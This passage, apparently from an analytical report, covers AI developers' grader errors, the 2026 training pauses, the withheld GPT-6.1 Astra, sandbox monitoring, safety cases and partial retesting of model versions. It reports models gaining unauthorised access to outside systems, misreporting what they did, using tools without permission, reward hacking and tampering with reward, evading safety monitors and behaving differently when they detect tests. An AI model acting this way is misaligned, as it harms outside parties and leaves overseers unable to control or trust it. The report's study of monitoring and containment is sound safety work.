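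Less evidence is available for OpenAI. The company has added results from its full monitorability suite to the system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3, an earlier reasoning model. It has also released some of the test data and code so that other developers can report the same scores. Outsiders can use these results as a baseline and would notice a large decline in a later model. But a steady score wouldn't prove that the fix had worked, because the score also stayed steady while the affected grader was in use. The results of OpenAI's automatic scan would be better evidence if the company published them for each new model.

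### Prevention compared with retraining

Redwood Research estimates that noticing Anthropic's main error while it was affecting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood describes this part of its article as wild speculation about what happened inside the company. It supposes that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

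The estimate of a few hours assumes that someone could have found the error by reading 100 random samples of what the graders received. This depends heavily on how common the error was:

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 0.2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Redwood used the 8% figure that Anthropic had reported for Mythos Preview. If the later estimate of 0.2% for Opus 4.6 is right, someone reading 100 random samples from that model would probably have missed the error. Reading a few samples from every environment would have been more likely to catch it, since the error was concentrated in three kinds of task.

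Redwood also suggests an automatic test. A program takes a finished attempt, changes only the chain of thought and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader can probably see the reasoning. The program can repeat this on thousands of attempts, so even an error in 0.1% of episodes would be fairly easy to find. Engineers would build the test once, which accounts for most of the expense and belongs to D in the cost formula. Running it on each new version would add a little to E.

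Repairing a trained model costs much more. If a person-week costs $10,000, the two person-weeks for the check cost $20,000. The final post-training run for the Think version of Olmo 3 cost about $193,000 in compute. At those prices, the check would pay for itself if it cut the chance of repeating one such run by just over 10 percentage points. Anthropic's main error affected at least three models, and its training runs are probably far larger than Olmo's. Even if Redwood's estimate is ten times too low, prevention is likely to be cheaper than retraining.

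This comparison has a weakness: a company pays for retraining only if it chooses to retrain. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have replaced a released model because of these errors. They instead lost confidence in their models' reasoning, and nobody has estimated the cost of that loss.

Anthropic did restart a training run over a different fault. It had prepared examples that began with a model misbehaving, to teach the model to admit what it had done. Because of a bug, the model also learned to imitate the misbehaviour. According to Mowshowitz, an early version became about twice as likely to go along with harmful text presented as its own words as Mythos Preview had been at a similar stage. Fixing the bug largely removed the problem, but Anthropic still went back to a point before the faulty data and trained again from there. The retrained model became Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

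The damage from that bug was easy to measure, and Anthropic found the bug while the model was still in training, so it only had to repeat part of a run. The grading error was harder to undo because its damage was harder to measure and Anthropic found it later. By the time Anthropic disclosed the error, staff had been using early versions of Mythos Preview for six weeks, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were already on the market.

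### Why the models stayed in service

Anthropic judged that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not pose significant safety risks for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It warned that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

Anthropic defends itself partly by saying that it had never relied much on the chain of thought. It says it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It claims only that a model can't do long, step-by-step reasoning on a subject without some of it appearing in the text. Its case for safety also uses behavioural tests, monitoring of the model in use and security controls. Redwood accepts that Anthropic takes more care over the measures it relies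 on most.

This is a reasonable argument for keeping Mythos Preview in limited use, but a weaker one for treating the error as minor. Anthropic's risk assessment still depends partly on models being bad at keeping secrets, and the SHADE-Arena result suggests that Mythos Preview had become slightly better at keeping them. If the company later needs to rely more on written reasoning, it will have less reason to trust the reasoning of its existing models.

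OpenAI's justification was that its tests had found no substantial damage. Redwood Research agrees that serious damage is unlikely and says current models aren't capable enough for their misalignment to directly cause a catastrophe. It worries more that companies will make similar mistakes with stronger models, especially as AI systems do more of the development work.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the increase to incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, so the grading errors do not seem to have been the deciding factor.

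Redwood warns that later models trained on the affected models' text could inherit less informative reasoning. Withdrawing the affected models would not have removed that risk. Keeping their chains of thought out of future training data would cost much less than retraining them, but that data could be hard to replace if most recent models had the same fault.

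## OpenAI's withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and the 2026 training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic did not withdraw the models affected by the grading errors. Later in 2026, both companies stopped work on several models at once to repair their training and testing systems. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to release.

### The regression in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to add its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and Codex in October. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in internal tests the new model was less honest than its predecessors about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also took actions without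 asking permission, such as using external tools and services. However, NDTV Profit reports that the model improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a meeting room, but every room is taken. A lazy assistant gives up. One that oversteps its authority cancels a colleague's booking, and a dishonest one then tells the user that a room was free.

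The way a grader scores such attempts could reduce one fault and worsen another. If it gives 10 points for a booked room and 0 for stopping to ask, training favours cancelling the colleague's booking. If the grader penalises the cancellation but detects it only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 20 points before asking scores better on average. Giving 4 points for asking lowers that threshold to 12. But the model then scores higher by asking at once whenever an honest attempt has less than a 40% chance of success, so it gives up on hard tasks again.

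OpenAI hasn't confirmed that this is what happened. However, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying there is a trade-off "for anything regarding safety and alignment".

The press accounts give no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the size of its regression from GPT-6 Astra is unknown. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise in which OpenAI tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations. A successor that matched GPT-6 Astra could therefore still have carried out unauthorised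 attacks.

### What OpenAI saves by keeping the base model

OpenAI plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Jain said the company would look for the root cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. OpenAI therefore keeps the pretraining but has to repeat at least some of the reinforcement learning, after fixing the tasks or graders that encouraged the wrong behaviour. It also has to test the new model and refit any safeguards that read its activations.

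Post-training took about 8% of the compute in the final runs for the Think version of Olmo 3. OpenAI doesn't publish its figures, and reinforcement learning may take a much larger share of its compute.

The choice also depends on whether repeating only the later steps is likely to work. Suppose a model costs 100 to make: 80 for the base, 15 for reinforcement learning and 5 for testing. Repeating the last two steps costs 20. If that fails, the developer starts again from pretraining and pays another 100. If the chance of failure is q, trying the repeat first costs 20 + 100q on average, which is less than 100 if q is below 80%. If reinforcement learning instead costs 50 and the base 45, with testing still at 5, the repeat costs 55 and q has to be below 45%. Keeping the base can therefore be sensible even if the developer is far from sure that it is sound.

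OpenAI's plan implies that it expects more reinforcement learning to be enough. GPT-6 Astra's better results would support that view if it shares a base with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the accounts of the cancellation don't cover whether it does.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that reinforcement learning alone can cause this kind of damage. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments (practice tasks with their tools and graders) where cheating could earn a high score. The model was then willing to attack simulated outside systems, tamper with its own reward and try to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, it had not behaved nearly as badly in the cybersecurity simulations. But an ordinary training run contains a much smaller share of faulty environments, and Anthropic says cheating in training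 isn't the only cause of misalignment.

Even if a retrained GPT-6.1 Astra passes OpenAI's tests, some doubt will remain. Repeating training until a model passes may teach it to do well on those particular tests. Existing tests have also missed serious problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared only when staff began using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, then added tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal the severe misalignment it later found in its cybersecurity incidents.

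### Why one fault stopped several models

The summer pauses followed incidents in which both companies' models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, and a similar incident in training led to OpenAI's September pause. The main stoppages were:

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
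| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

OpenAI stopped some of GPT-6 Astra's training during its first pause, although that model had no part in the July incident that led to the pause. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't the model involved in September either. OpenAI stopped work on other models because the weakness was in the infrastructure they shared. During reinforcement learning, models run code and use tools in isolated computing environments called sandboxes, and many runs use the same sandbox software, network controls and internal services. If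 one model finds a gap, removing that model leaves the gap open to every other model capable of finding it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company restarted its research. OpenAI first stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or reach the internet through tools. It then restored a more limited way to run code and checked each job separately before letting it resume. Some jobs could continue under the new controls, while others had to wait until engineers moved them to stronger sandboxes. In the cost formula, designing the new sandbox counts towards D because OpenAI does it once, while moving and checking each job is a recurring cost.

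Here is an invented comparison. Repairing one training system costs 10, and every run that depends on it loses 3 for each week it stands idle. The company has five runs in progress and needs two weeks for a repair:

| | Engineering | Idle runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared system, made safe before the runs start | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared system, repaired during the runs | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Five separate systems, one faulty | 10 | 6 | 16 |
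| Five separate systems, all faulty | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The shared system costs more to repair than separate systems if separate systems would have limited the fault to one run, and less if every team would have made the same mistake. In practice, a company can give idle processors other work, which would reduce the figure of 30 but not the delay to each model.

Both companies reduced some of this sharing in 2026. After the July incident, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Anthropic retired some of its own shared services as part of a security effort that began in April.

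A pause can also delay safety work, because alignment researchers use the same clusters. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new sandboxes first. When Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations, it temporarily lost a source of evidence about what its unreleased models could do.

### Monitoring added during the pauses

Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and the training runs it considered most dangerous. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

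OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. This adds more to R, the cost of training each version, than to the cost of serving customers. If generating attempts takes two-thirds of the compute in a reinforcement learning run, monitoring adds about 13% to the cost of the run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors.

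The September incident was an early test of the new system. According to Mint, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. The delay in stopping the run was a bigger weakness than detection, which was fairly quick.

### Anthropic's earlier repairs

Anthropic had begun repairing its training system before the July incidents. In February, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, a smaller loss than withholding a fully trained model, then changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

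By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It had also found the leaks that let graders see the chain of thought. In April, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system around a common specification. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and returned them to use only after repairing them.

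A common specification makes future checks less work, since one program can examine every environment in the same way. But someone still has to act on the results. Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed flags on some environments as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

Also in April, Anthropic began a wider effort to improve security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. At $10,000 per person-week, ten weeks of the engineers' time would cost $15 million, not including the cost of delaying products.

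Anthropic's spring work on the environments didn't prevent the July incidents. Anthropic says it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It suspects the incidents would have been worse without the spring work, and the experiment with 80 faulty environments gives that some support.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 29 September, the day after news of the cancellation, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before frontier reinforcement learning. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, to the training run.

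The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposed safeguards under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, and graders wouldn't see the chain of thought. Staff would use the strongest available models to test the sandboxes and keep records that nobody could alter.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes who would approve a training run. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the training. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If staff failed to acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The automatic pause could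 shorten delays like the one in September, provided staff can't keep a run going just by acknowledging an alert.

Another proposal is that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example as a grader or to generate training data, so that they can remove its influence on other models. A record of these uses would have helped with the goblin habit.

A company can reuse part of a safety case. If it claims that a training run can't reach the internet, it can keep the same description of the network for the next run. But it has to repeat the tests in which an older model failed to escape, because those results are weak evidence about a stronger model. If the new tests reveal a gap in the shared network, every safety case that relies on that network fails.

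OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that passes would need separate checks before staff or customers use it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the plan a good list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks and would count an attempt at serious misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

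By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

### The cost of stopping late

OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, without live internet access. During the pause, it had used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences and had repaired those they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a replacement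 for GPT-6.1 Astra by early December.

The pauses offer some support for the view that a developer can add safety work late without a long delay. Each general halt at OpenAI lasted two weeks or less, and the company released GPT-6 Astra soon after the first one. It also kept the base model for GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who sees the August pause as a positive sign. She argues that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period.

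However, an affordable repair can still cost much more than earlier prevention. OpenAI has not published a total cost, but it refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security effort. OpenAI also says the September pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic released its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day news of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation came out.

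The August pause also left work undone, and OpenAI, which restarted its largest run on 28 August, had to stop again about three weeks later. Some of the burden fell on others. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mowshowitz argues that some interference might be acceptable if the possible damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if the damage could be unlimited.

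The pauses are better evidence that postponing work on containment and monitoring is costly than that developers can afford to postpone it. Engineers already knew how to isolate untrusted code and restrict network access, and they could have done more of that work before the runs began. GPT-6.1 Astra is different because no developer can fully test a model's behaviour before training it, although OpenAI could perhaps have noticed the regression at an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Some late corrections are therefore unavoidable, and companies should schedule time for them.

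Anthropic has since planned a delay before pretraining, when delays are cheaper. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the main aims were to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic said no security incident had prompted the decision. The delay may lose the company sales, but it doesn't have to discard any training and can still change the pretraining data.

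## How much of a new version is tested again

Developers lower the cost of retesting, E, by repeating only some tests on each new version and relying on an older version's results for the rest. Company policies, an EU code and a California law each set out when a change is large enough to need a new assessment or report.

### What Anthropic reran for Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a long system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. The updated Claude Opus 4.1 followed on 5 August with a 22-page supplement. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) attributes the shorter treatment to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, which required comprehensive testing only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested that way.

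A model could meet that standard by improving on automated tests of dangerous abilities by the amount expected from a fourfold increase in effective compute, or by accumulating six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute includes better training methods as well as more computing, so doubling training efficiency counts the same as doubling the hardware.

Opus 4.1 came out about eleven weeks after Opus 4, and Anthropic judged its gains to be incremental. It therefore ran the catastrophic-risk tests voluntarily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, reads the rule the same way. The company divided the work roughly as follows:

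| Subject | Run on Opus 4.1 | Left out or carried over from Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | Single replies, in English | Other languages |
| Alignment | 1,160 simulated conversations and a blackmail scenario | The rest of a longer assessment |
| Biological weapons | Automated tests | Trials with human participants, probing by experts |
| AI research ability | Unsaturated tests from one internal suite, a coding benchmark | A second internal suite, a staff survey |
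| Cybersecurity | Some of the challenges earlier models had not mastered | The other challenges |
| Government testers | Nothing new | Their assessments of Opus 4 |

Most results barely changed from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of prohibited requests, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4, and both models refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, and Opus 4 solved 16.

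The alignment check was cheap because models carried out most of it. An auditing agent built on Opus 4 used 290 scenarios to hold 1,160 conversations with each model being compared. A model then scored the transcripts on eight criteria. The share showing cooperation with extreme misuse fell by about 25%. Anthropic ran four more scorers on the same transcripts to look for changes relevant to the model's own welfare, so it didn't have to generate a second set.

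The results were more mixed for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to satisfy the letter of a task. Opus 4.1 cheated more often than Opus 4 on four of the six measures Anthropic published. For example, the rate rose from 9% to 12% on coding problems that invite cheating, but fell from 15% to 10% in one of the training environments. The six figures average 18.2% for both models, but Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 might cheat somewhat more often in real use.

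Anthropic also rechecked its figures for the old model and found a mistake. One test gave models impossible programming tasks with an instruction not to cheat. The original system card reported that Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time, but the correct figure was 19%. If Anthropic had compared the new model's 18% with the published 5%, it would have seen a serious regression that had not happened. If the published figure had been too high instead, the comparison could have hidden a real regression. Anthropic corrected the original card on 2 September, four weeks after publishing the correct figure in the addendum.

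### Triggers in developers' policies

Anthropic adopted the six-month limit in its rule to avoid rushed tests. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), an earlier version required evaluations every three months. In 2024, the company finished one round three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The limit used calendar time because Anthropic had no precise way to measure how much fine-tuning had added.

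Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this arrangement. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that cover all of its deployed models together. According to a third-party summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, the company must publish a discussion of how the model's abilities change the risk analysis. This trigger depends more on judgement than the old rule, which used a number and a date to decide when to repeat a comprehensive assessment.

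Outside review is limited. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that an independent reviewer must examine a Risk Report if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and it concerns a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review. A further revision in May changed how the company updates its risk assessment for a single model between reports.

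Anthropic still tests each model, but it often justifies a release by comparing the model with a stronger one. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, and concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. It also found Claude Sonnet 5.5 no more capable than its most advanced models and weaker than Opus 5.5 on most tests. But a model no more capable than Mythos Preview could still do more harm if far more people can use it, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners.

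Other companies set their triggers differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the versions in force in December 2025:

| Developer | When a new or updated model needs further assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguard reports don't address |
| Google DeepMind | It is the first outside release of a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
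| Amazon | A major update could meaningfully enhance its underlying capabilities |
| Microsoft | Six months have passed since the last screening |
| Naver | Three months have passed, or performance has increased sixfold |

OpenAI's policy also covers every frontier model it plans to release, and any change in deployment that invalidates the existing reports, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model. It covers an incremental update if the model's capability rises by an unexpectedly large amount. OpenAI added further safety reviews after the 2026 pauses.

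A developer has to measure an increase to know whether it is unexpectedly large. The policies therefore depend on a cheap automated screen for most updates, followed by expensive testing only when the screen shows a large enough change. Google DeepMind describes its automated benchmarks as this kind of screen. This approach misses changes that the screen doesn't detect, and most screens measure capability. A model can become less honest without becoming more capable, and OpenAI caught a decline in honesty in GPT-6.1 Astra because it also tested behaviour.

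### The EU code's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to identify a model's systemic risks before release, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they aren't. They don't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

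The code also allows a specific discount. A developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model" and treat it as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The reference model has to meet these conditions:

1. It went on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a report to the EU's AI Office.
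2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen with the new model. The new model's scores on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin, although the developer can disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

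A model that qualifies gets these reductions:

| Duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Testing by independent outside evaluators before release | Waived for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Waived for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publishing a summary of the report | Waived |
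| Identifying risks, running the comparison benchmarks and reporting to the AI Office at release | Still required |

Opus 4.1 shows how the conditions might work, though Anthropic did not present its addendum as a use of this provision. Opus 4 was already on the market in July 2025, so it could serve as a reference without having gone through the code's own assessment. Anthropic would then need to explain the two extra hacking challenges that Opus 4.1 solved, and could argue that they were a minor increase with no material effect on the risk of cyberattacks.

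In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls the provision broad. He gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little work left to do specifically on them. Most of the effort goes into the most capable model, where a new danger is most likely to appear first.

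The developer can lose this saving if the reference model loses its status, perhaps because a serious incident reveals that its risks were unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Sharing one reference among several models concentrates this risk, much as sharing a grader does. If four models rely on one reference and each skipped outside testing worth 1, the developer saved 4 but may have to spend all of it within the same six months, while the four models are already in use.

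The code limits long chains of comparison by requiring a reference model to have completed the full assessment, unless it was released before the code's publication. As the code is worded, a model that had a reduced assessment can't become the reference for its own successor. The conditions still leave room for disagreement about what counts as "negligible" or "minor". The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that, according to the European Commission, is meant to keep the code's application coherent.

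A developer has to revise its report on a model already on sale if something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Further post-training, new tools or more computing per answer can do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53 is binding, but it mainly requires disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The National Law Review notes that the heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates,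 exceeded $500 million.

These large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", as the statute sets no numerical threshold. A company can therefore set a high threshold for retesting, but it must do so publicly and is legally required to follow the framework it publishes.

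### What testing costs

Running an automated test on one more model is fairly cheap. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks such as coding and web navigation, using nine models and nine benchmarks. That is about $1.84 per attempt, or $4,400 per model. Costs rise quickly when tasks are long or a tester allows many attempts. Anthropic gave each model up to 30 attempts at each of the 35 hacking challenges, or up to 1,050 attempts per model for a single test.

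Building a good test costs much more. For *HCAST* (2025), a set of software tasks, Rein, Becker and colleagues at METR recorded 563 attempts by skilled people, totaling more than 1,500 hours, to measure how long each task takes a human. At 40 hours a week and the $10,000 per person-week assumed earlier, the recordings alone would cost about $375,000. METR can reuse them for every later model, so their cost is part of D, the development cost. If ten models use them, the cost per model falls to about $37,500.

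When tests involve experts, much of the expense recurs with every version. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess. If three people worked on each for four weeks, the 48 person-weeks would cost $480,000 at the same rate. The four teams could work in parallel, but four weeks would still have been more than a third of the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This expense and delay explain why Anthropic kept the automated tests and dropped those that needed human participants.

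### How a shared test suite ages

A shared suite also makes a change in the score easier to interpret, because the questions stay the same. But the questions become less informative the longer a developer keeps using them.

One reason is saturation. Once models score close to the maximum, a test can't detect further improvement, and a high score no longer rules anything out. In a test of whether models could design DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening, Opus 4.1 and its predecessor had already saturated two of the five criteria. Anthropic gave low priority to saturated tests, which was sensible for comparing the two models. But the set of informative tests shrinks with every generation unless somebody writes harder ones, which adds to D again.

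Test questions can also leak into the training data. A model trained on the answers scores well without the ability, and a model trained on a safety test may behave well only on questions that resemble it. The EU code's examples of good practice include keeping test data separate and respecting canary strings, which are unique markers that test authors put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. Signatories also can't train on outside evaluators' test runs without permission. These precautions don't help when people discuss the questions online without the marker.

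The third problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it doesn't detect a test and never when it does. If it detects 10% of tests, the measured rate is 1.8%. If the next version detects half of them but otherwise behaves identically, the measured rate falls to 1%. The developer would see an improvement, even though the rate of misbehaviour in real use would still be 2%.

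Anthropic noticed slightly more signs that the model suspected a test in Opus 4.1 than in Opus 4, though only where a human could also have spotted the test. The concern has grown since. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card is sometimes more reassuring than its evidence supports. It cites the model's awareness of evaluations and the use of very similar models as judges. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. But comparing two versions on the same test works only if both are equally likely to treat it as real, and successive Claude models may not be.

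OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise by reusing real conversations, a method described in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model and removes identifying details and the earlier model's last reply. The new model then writes its own reply, and an automated grader checks it for misbehaviour. With this method, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information.

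The earlier model's traffic costs almost nothing to collect and new traffic keeps arriving, so this kind of suite goes out of date more slowly. It works best for faults that are common in ordinary use. A misbehaviour that occurs once in a million replies will probably not appear in a sample of 100,000. Old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only after they learn what the new model can do.

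### Negative flips

Even a fresh test can hide a regression if the developer looks only at the total. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for this in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on updating image classifiers. The negative flip rate is the share of all test items that the old version passed and the new version fails:

negative flip rate = (items the old version passed and the new one fails) ÷ (all items)

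Suppose a developer tests two versions on the same 1,000 prompts. The old model handles 950 correctly and the new one 955:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passed | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old model failed | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

The overall success rate rose by half a percentage point, but 20 prompts that the old model handled correctly now fail, a negative flip rate of 2%. These make up 44% of the new model's failures. They may matter more than the 25 new successes, because customers have adapted to the old model's weaknesses and safeguards were designed around them. For instance, if the old model reliably refused to explain one kind of fraud, the developer may have no classifier for it.

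Opus 4.1 solved two more of Anthropic's hacking challenges than Opus 4, but this result is ambiguous in the same way. Opus 4.1 might have solved everything Opus 4 did and two more, or it might have solved five new challenges and failed three that Opus 4 had solved. For refusals, however, the published totals show that Opus 4.1 failed on 1.24% of prohibited requests, so the negative flip rate on that test can't have been higher than that.

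The developer can calculate the rate without extra test runs if it has kept the old model's result for each item. Some flips happen by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The developer can estimate how many by running the old model twice and counting the flips between the two runs. If 1.5% of items flip in this direction between those runs, a rate of 2% for the new model is weak evidence of a regression. A person still has to read the flipped items, because 20 failures scattered over many subjects are less worrying than 20 about the same weapon.

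### The case for partial retesting and the case against it

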